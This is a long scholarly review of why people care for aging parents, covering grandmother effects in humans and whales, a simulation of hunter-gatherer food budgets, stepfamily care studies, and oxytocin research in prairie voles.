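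Historical records cover enough births and deaths to test whether grandmothers affected survival. In 2004, Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues used records of several generations of premodern Finns and Canadians and found that women who lived longer after their reproductive years had more grandchildren (summarised in Riem and van der Straaten, 2024, *Grandmothers matter*). In Finnish genealogies from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Chapman, Lahdenperä and colleagues (2021) found that maternal grandmothers improved both their children's fertility and their grandchildren's survival (*Offspring fertility and grandchild survival enhanced by maternal grandmothers*).

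Long life and many grandchildren could have a common cause, such as wealth or good health that runs in families. *Grandmotherhood across the demographic transition* reports that having a living grandmother particularly benefited children between the ages of two and five, after weaning. This makes a common cause less likely to be the whole explanation, because family wealth should protect babies too, while a grandmother with spare food can help most once a child is weaned.

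Page and colleagues report that young Finnish children survived better if they had a grandmother aged between 50 and 75, but not if she was older. They attribute this to the older grandmothers' declining health. In 1790, only 36% of Finnish children had a living maternal grandmother, and *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* argues that such high mortality limited how strongly grandmothering could select for longer life.

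Finnish infants did best when their grandmother was alive but lived in another household, perhaps because a grandmother in the same house ate food that would otherwise have gone to the children. A cross-cultural analysis, *Living with own or husband's mother in the household*, similarly found that women who lived with their own or their husband's mother had fewer children. This could be because women with few children have more room for an old mother. But if living with her does leave fewer resources for children, selection should favor this form of filial care only when the parent contributes more than she uses.

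### Whales and elephants

Some toothed whales also live long after their last birth. Female resident killer whales off Washington State and British Columbia stop breeding at around forty and can live for decades more. Sons and daughters stay with their mother for life, so a grandmother usually swims with her daughters' young.

In *Postreproductive killer whale grandmothers improve the survival of their grandoffspring* (2019), Nattrass, Croft and colleagues used about forty years of photographic records to follow 378 whales with known maternal grandmothers. In a year when salmon abundance matched the 1979–1982 average, a whale whose grandmother had died within the past two years was 4.5 times as likely to die as one whose grandmother was alive. If the dead grandmother had been past breeding, the risk was 6.7 times as high. The calculation accounted for whether the whale's own mother had recently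 died.

Grandmothers seemed to matter most when salmon were scarce, which fits other evidence that old females lead the group to food. But the estimated range for this salmon effect included zero, and several statistical models fitted the data about equally well. An illness that spread through a family could also explain why some grandmothers and grandchildren died within two years of each other.

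An earlier study of killer whales, *The role of menopause and reproductive senescence in a long-lived social mammal* (Ward, Parsons and colleagues, 2009), found no strong support for the idea that menopause is an adaptation. Nattrass and colleagues had seven more years of data and separated recent deaths of grandmothers from earlier ones. The separation is a good reason to prefer their result, because a young whale that survives the first years without its grandmother may find other companions to follow.

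A comparison of toothed whale species suggests the same thing. Ellis, Franks and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of menopause in toothed whales*, estimated female lifespans in 32 species, five of which have menopause. Females in those five live about 40 years longer than females of the same size in other species, but they don't stop breeding any earlier. They also live long enough, on average, to see more than one grandchild reach maturity. In the other species, the time a female shares with her grandchildren is about a third of the time one grandchild takes to mature. These figures measure only the opportunity to help.

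The whale evidence differs from the human hypothesis in that Nattrass and colleagues found no sign that grandmothers shorten the gap between their daughters' births. If anything, the gap was slightly longer, perhaps because more first calves survived and still needed their mothers.

A grandmother can also be useful without menopause. Lahdenperä, Mar and Lummaa (2016), in *Nearby grandmother enhances calf survival and reproduction in Asian elephants*, studied working elephants in Myanmar. Among calves whose mothers were under twenty, the risk of death was eight times lower if their grandmother lived with them, whether or not she was still breeding.

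Grandmothers' help appears to have evolved in killer whales, but there is little sign that younger whales repay old ones. Tennessen, Holt and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent foraging strategies between populations of sympatric matrilineal killer whales*, attached recording tags to killer whales and counted the dives in which they caught fish. In the southern population, grown sons with a living mother made 3.9 such dives an hour and sons without one made 1.6, which could mean they were catching fish for her. But this compares only four males with three, and in the northern population, sons with a living mother caught slightly less than those without. The tags also couldn't show who ate the fish. Other research on northern whales found that mothers and grandmothers do a disproportionate share of the giving.

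### Hagen's simulation of family food

*Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* (Hagen, 2026) simulates the food budget of a whole hunter-gatherer family, whereas most research on grandmothers examines what one helper adds. In the model, a woman has her first child at 20 and another every three or four years until a set age. The model adds up what she, her husband and their dependent children eat and produce in each year of her life, allowing for deaths. Hagen ran it with 7,776 combinations of assumptions, such as how quickly people learn to forage and how much adults can produce.

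The table shows the average daily balance, in calories, over the woman's adult life. A negative figure means that families of that kind could not feed themselves even if those with a surplus gave all of it to those in need.

| Age at last birth | Births every three years | Births every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +225 | +327 |
| 38 | −40 | +148 |
| 50 | −332 | −78 |
| 60 | −503 | −248 |

Hunter-gatherer women typically have their last child at about 38. If they kept having children until 60, they would still have small children to feed when their grown children most needed help with their own. A woman who stops at 38 and has had a child every three years begins to have food to spare at about 45, when her eldest child is 25 and may have two small children.

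Older children are essential to this result. On average, dependent children produced 60% of the energy they used, and without their contribution the population ran short of food unless adults were exceptionally productive. Older children had little place in earlier theories of menopause, partly because researchers had often counted only the food children brought back to camp. Researchers who followed Hadza children on foraging trips found that they often gathered more calories in a day than an adult needs.

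Fathers matter too, because many of the surviving grandparents with food to give would be widowers. By the time the wife would be 50, usually only one parent is still alive, and the survivor is nearly as likely to be the husband (45%) as the wife (54%).

Hagen thinks the results support both the grandmother hypothesis and a rival hypothesis in which grandparents of both sexes provide for the young. His model can't distinguish between them because it doesn't specify who gives food to whom. It also assumes that couples keep having children at the same rate however hungry they are, whereas real families might wait longer between births.

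The simulation makes it more likely that young families needed food from others, but less likely that they needed it from a grandmother in particular. The value of caring for her depends on how much the family would lose if she died. If a teenage brother or a grandfather could make up most of the food, keeping her alive would benefit her daughter less. The grandmother would then be most valuable for what the others could not easily replace, such as knowing where to find food in a bad year.

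### Do daughters give more care when they have more to gain?

Arnot and Mace believed their 2021 study was the first to test an evolutionary account of care for elderly parents on real families. They started from a model by Garay and colleagues, in which a parent's help lets a daughter have more children. A daughter who can no longer have children gains less from this help, so she should spend less time on her parents and more on her grandchildren.

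Arnot and Mace used data from a British study of people born in a single week of 1958. They selected the 934 women who had a living parent and at least one grandchild. All were 55 or 56, and 98 were still menstruating. Women who no longer menstruated gave their parents 35% fewer hours of help than those who still did (rate ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.97) and gave their grandchildren 55% more (1.55, 1.19 to 2.02), after adjustment for the women's health, jobs, education and several other factors.

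Both results are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for the one about parents is weak. Arnot and Mace compared statistical models with and without the women's fertility status using the AIC, a measure of how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. For care of parents, including fertility improved the AIC by only 0.90, and they consider a model within 2 points of the best to be almost as good. For care of grandchildren, the improvement was 6.59.

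The comparison slightly understates the evidence for the first result. The statistical model estimated separately whether a woman belonged to a group that could give no help and how many hours the other women gave. The comparison therefore penalized the addition of fertility twice, although fertility made a clear difference only to the hours. Even so, the interval for the difference in hours comes close to 1, which would mean no difference.

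Before adjustment, the difference was also reversed, with women who had stopped menstruating giving their parents a median of two hours of help a week and the others one. Adjustment can legitimately reverse such a difference. Women with jobs gave their parents 65% fewer hours, for example, so if more of the menstruating women had jobs, the raw figures would hide any greater willingness to help. But a result that appears only after adjustment depends on having adjusted for the right things. The difference in help with grandchildren appears without adjustment, with medians of 20 hours a month for women who had stopped menstruating and 13.5 for the others.

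A more basic difficulty, which Arnot and Mace acknowledge, is that hardly any woman of 55 will conceive, even if she still menstruates. An evolved tendency might respond to bodily signs of fertility rather than the real chance of a baby, but women who reach menopause late also tend to be healthier and better off. Arnot and Mace adjusted for health and education, but their measures, a single question about health and the age at which each woman left school, may miss much of the difference.

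The study also didn't measure how useful the parents were. They were in their early eighties on average, past the age at which Finnish grandmothers stopped affecting their grandchildren's survival. The study tested whether daughters help more when they could gain more from a parent's help, not whether useful parents receive more care.

Evidence from South Korea bears more directly on that question. *Longitudinal Patterns of Grandchild Care in South Korea* reviews research indicating that grandparents who look after grandchildren receive money from their adult children in return, and that those who do a lot of it are more likely to expect money. Useful parents do seem to receive more here, but the money may just be payment for childcare. The evidence would support the repayment account only if the children also gave these parents more help with their health and daily needs.

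### Care for parents who can no longer help

The British data suggest that help increases as parents become frail, whereas it should decrease if usefulness governed care. Arnot and Mace found that daughters' hours of help rose by about 4% for each year of their mother's age (1.04, interval 1.00 to 1.08). At that rate, a mother of 88 would receive nearly 50% more help than a mother of 78, although she could probably do less for the family. Hours of help were also about twice as high (2.14 times) when only the father was alive, perhaps because he had no wife to look after him.

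Age is only a rough guide to frailty, and the interval for the mother's age extends to the value for no effect. A stronger test would follow the same families before and after a parent became disabled, and compare parents who could still look after a child with those who could not. The British figures, though limited, are consistent with parents receiving more care when they need it.

The Agta figures give some reason to think that helpless old age may have been common enough in the past for selection to act on it. Six of the 29 grandmothers were 60 or over, and they did almost no childcare. The study didn't count any food or knowledge they may have contributed, or record what care they received. Still, old women who do little for their grandchildren are not found only in rich countries.

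Greater care for needier parents fits the attachment account better than strict repayment. It fits compassion or a sense of duty equally well, and it doesn't rule out an unconditional form of the innate tendency to honour parents that Garay and colleagues proposed.

Carers also speak of repaying help their parents gave long ago. *Aging and Caring*, an interview study from Nigeria, found that this delayed reciprocity was the main form of reciprocity behind care for older people. Some carers also wanted their own children to learn from their example. One woman of 56 said that her children had seen her look after her parents and were now imitating her. Neither motive depends on the parent still being useful. However, people may describe their motives more neatly in an interview than they experience them while giving care.

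## Genetic relatedness or shared upbringing: which predicts care for parents?

Most people grow up with their genetic parents, so when a woman cares for the mother who raised her, her care could depend on their relatedness, their years together, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers have to study families in which a child lived with an unrelated parent or apart from a related one.

### Recognising relatives by cues

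Even in those families, a large effect of upbringing would not refute kin selection. Children cannot perceive their mother's genes, so selection can favour helping relatives only if children can somehow tell who their relatives are. *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* quotes Hamilton, who imagined an individual that learned which neighbours were close relatives and helped only them.

A rule such as "help the woman who fed you" could work well enough. If 95% of women who nurse and raise a child are its genetic mother and the rest are unrelated to it, a child's relatedness to the woman who fed it averages 0.475, almost as high as the 0.5 for a certain mother. A similar rule for men would be less reliable. Among the Aka, an African foraging people, 18% of children aged 11 to 15 live with their mother and a stepfather, according to figures cited in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*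 (Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues, 2020). If all the other children lived with their genetic father, relatedness to the man in the household would average 0.82 × 1/2 = 0.41. A child could improve on this rule by helping a man less if he joined the household late.

An adopted daughter who cares for her adoptive mother may be following the same rule that leads other children to care for their genetic parents, even though the two share no recent ancestry. But the attachment account also predicts that she will care for whoever protected her in childhood, and so does the idea that people repay their upbringing. Because all three explanations predict an effect of upbringing, finding one doesn't distinguish between them. A more informative test is whether relatedness still matters when two parents have done the same amount of the upbringing.

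The best-known research on such cues concerns siblings. In 2007 the psychologists Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked people about growing up with each sibling, then compared the answers with how much they helped that sibling and how strongly they objected to sex between siblings. Having seen one's own mother care for the sibling as a newborn predicted both, as did the number of years the two had lived together. Years together mattered mainly for people who had not seen the sibling as a newborn, which is always the case with an older sibling. Lieberman and her colleagues proposed that the mind combines these cues into a single estimate of relatedness, which affects both generosity and sexual aversion.

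*Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* also describes seeing one's mother nurse a baby as the strongest cue that the baby is a sibling. Later tests of the cues have had mixed results. In *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, Luo (2011) predicted that being within about three years of a sister's age would strengthen a man's aversion to incest only if he had not seen their mother care for her as a newborn, and the results fitted this prediction. In *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, years of living with a sister affected women's reactions to incest, but years of living with a brother did not show the same pattern.

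None of this research tested how children recognise a parent, and children cannot observe their own birth. By analogy, a child would recognise its mother as the woman who nursed and looked after it from its first months, and its father as the man who lived with the mother and child from the start. Physical resemblance may also help, since Gyuris and colleagues report that people can recognise kin from physical cues more often than expected by chance. Adults also tell children who their parents are. If children use these cues, how early a parent arrived in the child's life should matter, as well as how long the parent stayed.

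### How much German stepchildren help

Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Step-Gap in Upward Support*, measured help to parents and stepparents directly. They used a German survey of people in their late twenties and late thirties, with 8,949 pairs of an adult child and a parent or stepparent, including 984 stepparent pairs. The children rated how often they had helped each parent in the past year, from 0 (never) to 4 (very often). Practical help meant shopping, housework or yard work, and emotional support meant talking over the parent's worries. The averages below are adjusted for factors including the parent's age and the travel time between their homes.

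| Parent | Practical help | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Stepparent, never lived with the child | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Stepparent, 5 years together in childhood | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Stepparent, 17 years together in childhood | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Biological parent, whole childhood together | 1.19 | 1.65 |
| All biological fathers | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| All biological mothers | 1.22 | 1.87 |

Seventeen years in the same home, compared with none, narrows the gap in practical help by about half, from 0.68 to 0.33, and the gap in emotional support by just over a quarter, from 0.94 to 0.68. Adult children rarely gave money to any parent, and the number of years they had lived with a stepparent made no difference to how much they gave that stepparent.

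The comparison probably overstates the remaining gap between biological parents and stepparents. Nearly all the stepparents who had lived with a child for long were stepfathers, whereas the figures for biological parents combine mothers and fathers. Fathers receive less than mothers, though both are related to the child by 1/2. If we compare the long-resident stepparents with biological fathers only, the gap at seventeen years is about 0.20 for practical help and 0.37 for emotional support. These gaps are rough estimates, because the figures come from different statistical models and some of the fathers had moved out. Each seventeen-year estimate also has a standard error of 0.10, so the gap in practical help is only about twice the standard error. Few stepparents had lived with the child for close to seventeen years. The average was 2.7 years for stepfathers and 0.8 for stepmothers.

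Hämäläinen and colleagues calculated years together by subtracting the child's age at the stepparent's arrival from 18. More years with a stepfather therefore always means that he arrived when the child was younger, so the study cannot separate the effects of duration and early arrival. Kin recognition would make the first years especially important, while repayment would depend on the total amount of care.

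Help to a stepfather may also be meant for the mother, as when a son mows the lawn at the house they share. The researchers controlled for how close each child felt to the stepparent's partner, but they did not know whom the child meant to help. They also had no information on the stepparents' health or on whether the stepparents had children of their own who could do the work. The parents' average ages ranged from the mid-fifties to the early sixties, so few would have needed nursing.

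Other measures also rise with time spent together. *Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* describes a study by Martin Daly and colleagues in which fathers guessed the opinions of their undergraduate children. Stepfathers guessed less accurately than genetic fathers, but more accurately the longer they had known the child. Stepfathers' spending on children rose with years of shared residence in a study of Xhosa adolescents' school expenses in South Africa, but not in an American study by the same team.

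### Stepfathers, stepmothers and divorced fathers in the Netherlands

Children whose parents divorced may differ from others in ways that affect all their relationships. A man who finds it hard to get on with people, for example, may be distant from both his stepfather and his mother. Kalmijn (2013), in *Adult children's relationships with married parents, divorced parents, and stepparents*, addressed this with a Dutch sample of 4,454 by comparing the same person's ties with different parents, as well as different people's ties with their parents.

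The differences between types of parent were large at first, but shrank greatly once Kalmijn controlled for how long each parent had lived with the child. Genetic relatedness still had a positive effect, but it was smaller than the effect of the parents having stayed married, especially for fathers. A divorced father is as closely related to his children as a married one, so relatedness can't account for the difference between them.

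Kalmijn, de Leeuw and colleagues (2019), in *Family Complexity into Adulthood*, deliberately surveyed many people from stepfamilies, 3,164 of whom had stepparents. Adult children described their parents and parents described their children, so the results did not depend on one side's memory. Once the researchers allowed for years of shared residence, stepfathers were at no disadvantage, but stepmothers still had much weaker ties with their stepchildren than mothers had with their own children. Comparisons within families suggested that these disadvantages did not arise simply because certain kinds of people divorce and remarry.

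A stepfather and a stepmother are equally unrelated to the child, so a direct effect of relatedness should put both at a disadvantage. Kalmijn and colleagues found that the biological mother usually keeps the family in touch, and that a father, biological or step, is closer to the children if he is her partner. A stepfather therefore has an advantage that a stepmother lacks, because she has taken the mother's place as the father's partner. According to Statistics Netherlands' *4 in 10 adults describe their stepfather as father*, 44% of adults who had lived with their mother's new partner after a divorce considered him their real father. The equivalent figure for stepmothers was 17%.

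Kin recognition is another possible explanation. If children identify a mother by early nursing and care, a stepmother who arrives when the child is six can't supply that cue. If they identify a father as the man who lives with their mother, a stepfather who arrives early supplies nearly the same cues as a genetic father. The two explanations make different predictions about women who adopt newborns. If early care is the cue, children should treat these women as they would genetic mothers.

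The help parents give may also matter. Population Europe describes a related Dutch study that compared the help people aged 25 to 45 received from each of their parents and stepparents, and found large differences between mothers and fathers. If stepfathers give more than stepmothers, adult children who simply return the help they get would favour stepfathers without relying on any cue to kinship.

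The Dutch studies used broader measures of relationship strength than the German study did. A man may feel as close to his stepfather as to his father but still expect someone else to provide care if the stepfather falls ill.

### Care for older American parents

American studies include more parents who are old enough to need care. The University of Michigan's *When Elder Care Is All in the Stepfamily* (2024) summarises research led by Sarah Patterson on older adults who needed help. Almost half of those with only biological children received care from their children, compared with fewer than a quarter of those in stepfamilies. The comparison is between families, so the lower figure includes biological children in stepfamilies who did less for their own parents. The research found no clear evidence of more unmet need in stepfamilies, and spouses or paid helpers may have done some of the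 work that children did in other families.

Parents without a partner make a cleaner test, because no spouse can provide the care and the child can't be helping a stepfather for the sake of a mother who lives with him. Pezzin, Pollak and Schone (2008), in *Parental Marital Disruption, Family Type, and Transfers to Disabled Elderly Parents*, studied disabled older Americans without partners. Hämäläinen and colleagues report that biological parents in this study received more practical and financial help than stepparents did. But an unpartnered stepfather has lost the wife who connected him to her children, through death or divorce, and this might weaken the tie however long he had raised them. The help a child gave also depended on the parent's other children, so a stepdaughter might do little because her stepfather's own daughter lives nearby.

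Schoeni, Freedman and colleagues (2022), in *The Strength of Parent–Adult Child Ties in Biological Families and Stepfamilies*, used time diaries, which avoid some of the errors people make when they estimate how often they see each other. Older parents with partners described everything they did on one weekday and one weekend day, and whom they were with. The study covered 1,156 parents and 7,377 observations, each pairing a parent with one adult child on one day. The table gives the chance, after adjustment, that a parent spent any time with a particular child that day.

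| Couple's children | Child of both partners | Parent's own child from an earlier relationship | Stepchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are children of both | 15.9% | – | – |
| Some are children of both | 23.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| None are children of both, and each partner brought children | – | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| None are children of both, and one partner brought children | – | 8.7% | 5.8% |

Only couples in which both partners had brought children show a clear difference between a parent's own children and stepchildren. The other two differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the study could have missed a real one. In the second row, the parent is equally related to the child of both partners and the child from an earlier relationship, yet was four times as likely to have spent time with the child of both partners. Children of both partners usually had both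 parents at home growing up, and about a quarter still lived with their parents.

Schoeni and colleagues did not measure how long each parent and child had lived together. In a subsample with fuller family histories, adjusting for the child's age when the couple married barely changed the results. This fits poorly with the idea that years of living together explain most of the gap, but age at the marriage is only a rough guide to those years, because a girl of eight whose father remarries may move in with him or visit every other weekend. The diaries also record any time together, so time at a family barbecue counts the same as time spent nursing a parent.

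### Adopted children

Adoption separates relatedness from upbringing better than remarriage does, because an adoptive mother can raise an unrelated child from its first weeks. But there is little direct evidence on how much adopted children later help her. *Mental Models of Attachment in Adoptive Parents and Children* notes that few adoption studies continue into adulthood. Large surveys often combine adoptees with other groups, and Schoeni and colleagues counted them as biological children. *Adult Children's Timing of Entry into Parenthood* included only 45 respondents who had lived with adoptive parents before the age of six, and it left out their early reports of contact with their parents because the questions had asked about biological parents.

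The research on adoptees' attachment is also thin. *Is Early Experience Destiny?* describes 40 adults whom Swedish families had adopted from abroad, more than half of them after the age of 18 months. On the Adult Attachment Interview, 47.5% were classified as secure, and the group did not differ significantly from a comparison group of mothers. With 40 people, the true figure could be from about 32% to 63%, so the sample was too small to rule out a considerable difference. People adopted later were more likely to be insecure, as expected if early care matters most, but they may also have spent longer in poor institutions.

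Studies of help from parents to their adult children have much larger samples. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch analysed two sets of European surveys, one of which included 15,168 pairs of grandmothers and their adult children. Grandparents were less likely to look after their stepchildren's children than their adopted children's children. Neither stepchildren nor adopted children are genetically related to the grandparent, so something other than relatedness must explain the difference. The finding also suggests another reason why stepparents receive less care in old age, since adult children may give less to people who babysat less for them.

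Adoptive parents are also unusual. They have chosen to have a child, often after years of trying, and agencies have checked that they can look after one. Gibson (2009) cites research by Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (not the biologist Hamilton) in which adoptive households invested more in children than households with two genetic parents. If adoptees gave their parents as much care as other children do, it could mean that relatedness has no effect, or that the adoptive parents' extra effort had offset its effect. Comparing adopted and biological children of the same parents would remove part of the problem, though parents may still treat the two differently.

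### Siblings who grew up together or apart

Gyuris and colleagues examined both relatedness and shared upbringing, but among siblings, so their study does not show how children treat their parents. They asked 196 people, mostly women, to describe their childhood relationships with 330 full, half- and stepsiblings. More closely related siblings had better relationships only if they had lived apart. Among those who had lived together, relatedness made no difference to overall relationship quality, although full siblings remembered more conflict.

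The second result is weaker evidence about unrelated siblings than it seems. Among the siblings who had lived together, the researchers counted 96 full siblings, 31 half-siblings with the same mother, and only two stepsiblings. Nearly all of them would have either seen their shared mother caring for a baby sibling or been that baby, so the strongest known cue to kinship was the same for most of the group.

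Gyuris and colleagues also describe a polygynous Mormon community in which full siblings and half-siblings with the same father grew up in one family. Their elders expected them to treat full and half-siblings alike, but as adults they felt closer to their full siblings and gave them more money and help with childcare. Growing up together did not cancel the effect of relatedness in this community. However, each mother nursed only her own children, so the children could have told full siblings from half-siblings by who nursed whom, without detecting genes.

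### How much difference remains

When stepparents and biological parents have lived with a child for the same number of years, Dutch stepfathers have no remaining disadvantage, but Dutch stepmothers still have a large one. German stepparents fall in between, since about half of the original gap in practical help remains, or less when they are compared with biological fathers. There is no comparable estimate for nursing and other heavy care in old age, because the American studies of care did not control for years of upbringing.

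The remaining gap in care is not all due to relatedness. Years spent living together are a crude measure of upbringing, because a stepfather may do less with a child each year than a father would. Stepchildren may also have two living parents to look after, and their neighbours may not expect them to care for a stepparent as well. Each of these would leave a gap even if relatedness had no effect.

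A study could settle much of this by following families in which a man raises two children of the same mother from infancy, one his own and one a stepchild. Researchers would record how much care he gave each child, then count the hours of help each gave him once he was widowed and disabled. Because the stepchild would always be the elder, researchers would need to subtract the usual difference in help between elder and younger siblings in families without a stepparent. Families with both adopted and biological children could be used to test mothers the same way, and there the adopted child could be the younger.

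Even then, the children would know who was related to whom. Studying families who used donated sperm could separate the effect of this knowledge from that of relatedness itself. In these families the father is present from birth but genetically unrelated to the child, and only some of the children know this. If children who know give their fathers less care than those who don't, and those who don't know give as much as genetic children, belief about kinship matters. If children who were never told still give less than genetic children raised in the same way, they may be responding to a physical cue such as resemblance or smell.

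## What oxytocin and vasopressin research shows about family bonds

However children recognize their parents, something in the brain must turn that recognition into affection and help. Researchers looking for this mechanism have mainly studied two hormones, oxytocin and vasopressin. Most of their experiments concern a mother's bond with her newborn or the bond between mates. The findings are relevant to children's care for their parents only if a grown child's bond with a parent relies on the same mechanism.

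### The hormones and the reward circuit

Oxytocin and vasopressin are closely related hormones, each made of nine amino acids. *The Molecular Basis of Love* explains that the hypothalamus makes both and the pituitary gland releases them into the blood. Oxytocin makes the womb contract during birth and makes the breasts release milk, while vasopressin helps the kidneys retain water. Nerve cells also release both hormones inside the brain, where they change how other nerve cells respond.

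A hormone acts only on cells that have a matching receptor. Oxytocin has its own receptor, and the vasopressin receptor that matters most for social behaviour is V1a. Oxytocin can also act through V1a, so an animal that lacks the oxytocin receptor may still respond to oxytocin.

Many of the receptors researchers study are in the brain's reward circuit. Midbrain cells in the ventral tegmental area release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens, which helps an animal learn to seek out food, mates and company.

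### How birth and contact make a mother

Many female rodents that have never given birth avoid pups or attack them. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* reports that in late pregnancy and after birth, the brain makes more oxytocin and has more receptors for it in regions that control maternal behaviour. Birth and suckling trigger the hormone's release.

Zhang (2022), in *The Neurobiology of Adult Caregiving*, summarises what happens next in the rodent brain. Pups activate the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. This area suppresses the circuit for avoiding pups and causes the ventral tegmental area to release dopamine into the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens normally inhibits another region, the ventral pallidum. Dopamine lifts this inhibition, so the pallidum can respond to the pups, and the mother approaches them, carries them back to the nest and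 licks them. Oxytocin acts at each stage, partly by increasing the release of dopamine.

In *Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell*, Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (2024) report that mouse mothers without the oxytocin receptor abandon their first litters, even when only the forebrain lacks it. But females that have never given birth can become maternal after repeated contact with pups. According to *From Parental Behavior to Sexual Function*, such females responded to pup calls about 50% faster if they had lived with an experienced mother and her pups than if they had lived with pups alone. These findings are encouraging for an account of filial care, because no event like birth prepares a daughter to care for her father.

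A ewe's bond with her lamb, like human family bonds but unlike a mouse's bond with her pups, is with a particular individual. She learns the lamb's smell within a few hours of birth and then usually drives other lambs away. In the 1980s, Barry Keverne, Keith Kendrick and their colleagues showed that either stimulating the birth canal or infusing oxytocin into the brain could make ewes that had not just given birth accept a lamb. *Failure in the mother-young communication in domestic mammals* (2025) calls oxytocin the main modulator of maternal responses around birth.

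### What infants feel for their mothers

These findings concern the mother, but filial care goes from child to parent. *Attachment Theory*, a review of clinical and molecular research, describes recordings from 15-day-old rodent pups separated from their mothers. Separation kept the pups' oxytocin cells active, and without this activity the pups did not seek closeness when their mothers returned. Oxytocin therefore seems to contribute to the infant's bond as well as the mother's.

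This is the closest animal evidence to the attachment account of filial care. But the pups were seeking comfort, and the experiments did not test whether they would later help their mothers. The review also cites studies linking insecure attachment in humans to chemical changes in the genes for oxytocin or its receptor. Those studies used tissue from outside the brain, and nobody knows whether the same changes occur inside it.

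### Prairie voles and their mates

The prairie vole, a small North American rodent, is one of the roughly 4% of mammal species that form lasting pairs, and it is the main laboratory animal for research on bonds between adults. A bonded vole huddles with its mate, attacks strangers and becomes distressed when the two are separated. In the standard test, a vole can move freely between its partner and a stranger of the same sex as the partner, and researchers time how long it huddles with each.

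Prairie voles have more oxytocin receptors in reward regions, including the nucleus accumbens, than montane voles, which do not form pairs (reviewed in *Advancing insights into the neuroendocrine basis of socio-sexual interactions in mammals*). This difference suggested that the receptor contributes to pair bonds, and experiments seemed to confirm it. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes how infusing oxytocin into females' brains made them prefer a partner to a stranger, unless they also received a drug that blocks the receptor. In males, blocking the vasopressin receptor V1a before mating could prevent both this preference and aggression towards strangers.

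In another experiment described in the same review, researchers gave females extra oxytocin receptors in the accumbens. The females became more affectionate towards their partners and took more care of unfamiliar pups. The same receptor in the same region can therefore influence both pair bonds and care for the young.

### Voles bred without the receptor

By the early 2020s, most researchers believed that voles could not form pair bonds without the oxytocin receptor. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by breeding three lines of voles without the receptor, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They confirmed that a molecule that normally attaches to the receptor did not attach in these voles, then housed each mutant with an ordinary vole of the opposite sex for a week.

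Males and females of all three mutant lines huddled more with their partners than with strangers, about as much as ordinary voles did. Most also attacked strangers, though the males of one line showed no significant difference in aggression between partner and stranger. The mutants looked after their pups too. Mice without the oxytocin receptor lose all their pups soon after birth because the mothers cannot release milk, but some of the mutant vole mothers nursed pups to weaning. They raised fewer pups than ordinary voles, and the pups weighed less.

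Berendzen and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from those of earlier experiments. The drugs used in the earlier work may have affected receptors other than the intended one. Voles that never had the receptor may have developed other ways to bond, or oxytocin may have worked through V1a instead. Larry Young, who carried out some of the early vole experiments, favours the explanation that the voles compensated for the missing receptor and thinks the earlier findings still stand, according to The Transmitter's *Mind blowing study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*.

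Genetically reducing the number of receptors in the accumbens also disrupted pair bonding, so imprecise drugs cannot be the whole explanation. Compensation is more plausible, but nobody has identified how it works. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin and no obvious change in V1a, although they checked V1a in only a few animals.

### Does the receptor make bonds faster or more selective?

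A week together might be long enough to hide a delay in forming a preference. Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues (2025), in *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, therefore tested mutant voles after the shortest time in which ordinary voles form one, about six hours for females and five days for males. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, used the same periods while recording activity in the nucleus accumbens through an implanted optical fibre. The two studies come from the same San Francisco laboratory and used the same mutant line, but their results differ.

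| Mutant voles tested | Sharma and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Females after 6 hours | No preference for the partner | Clear preference for the partner |
| Females after 1 day | Normal preference | Not tested |
| Males after 5 days | No preference as a group | 5 of 9 preferred the partner, 3 the stranger |
| Males after 7 days | Normal preference | Not tested |

The studies also had different results for how mutant females treat strangers at six hours. In the first study they huddled with strangers more than ordinary females did, and in the second they mostly avoided them. Both studies were small. Long and colleagues tested eight ordinary and ten mutant females, and the editors who assessed the earlier study called its evidence solid but asked for larger samples. The fibre and its cable might also have changed how the voles behaved.

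Long and colleagues conclude that oxytocin speeds up bonding but is not strictly necessary for it. Their own mutant females bonded at the usual time, so the evidence that oxytocin speeds up bonding in females comes from other studies. Blocking the oxytocin receptor with a drug during only the first few hours together delays partner preference, and extra receptors make it form sooner.

The results for males are more consistent. All ten ordinary males in the 2026 study preferred their partners, while a third of the mutants strongly preferred the stranger. The mutants' behaviour in their first half-hour with a female predicted whether they would prefer the partner or the stranger five days later, but this finding is based on only six or seven males, and Long and colleagues advise caution about it.

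Friendships between voles also seem to depend on the oxytocin receptor. For *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships* (2025), the biologist Annaliese Beery's team housed voles lacking the receptor with a same-sex companion from weaning to adulthood. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, voles without the receptor made friends more slowly than ordinary voles, and their friendships were less stable. Beery, Lopez and colleagues had warned in *Social selectivity and social motivation in voles* (2021) that bonds with mates, family members and peers may work differently.

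### In what sense oxytocin is necessary

Blocking the receptor in an ordinary adult shows whether that adult's brain relies on it to form bonds, while breeding an animal without the receptor shows whether a brain can form bonds by other means. The receptor can be necessary in the first sense but not the second. Similarly, someone blind from birth can avoid furniture that a blindfolded person would bump into, even though sighted people use their eyes to find their way.

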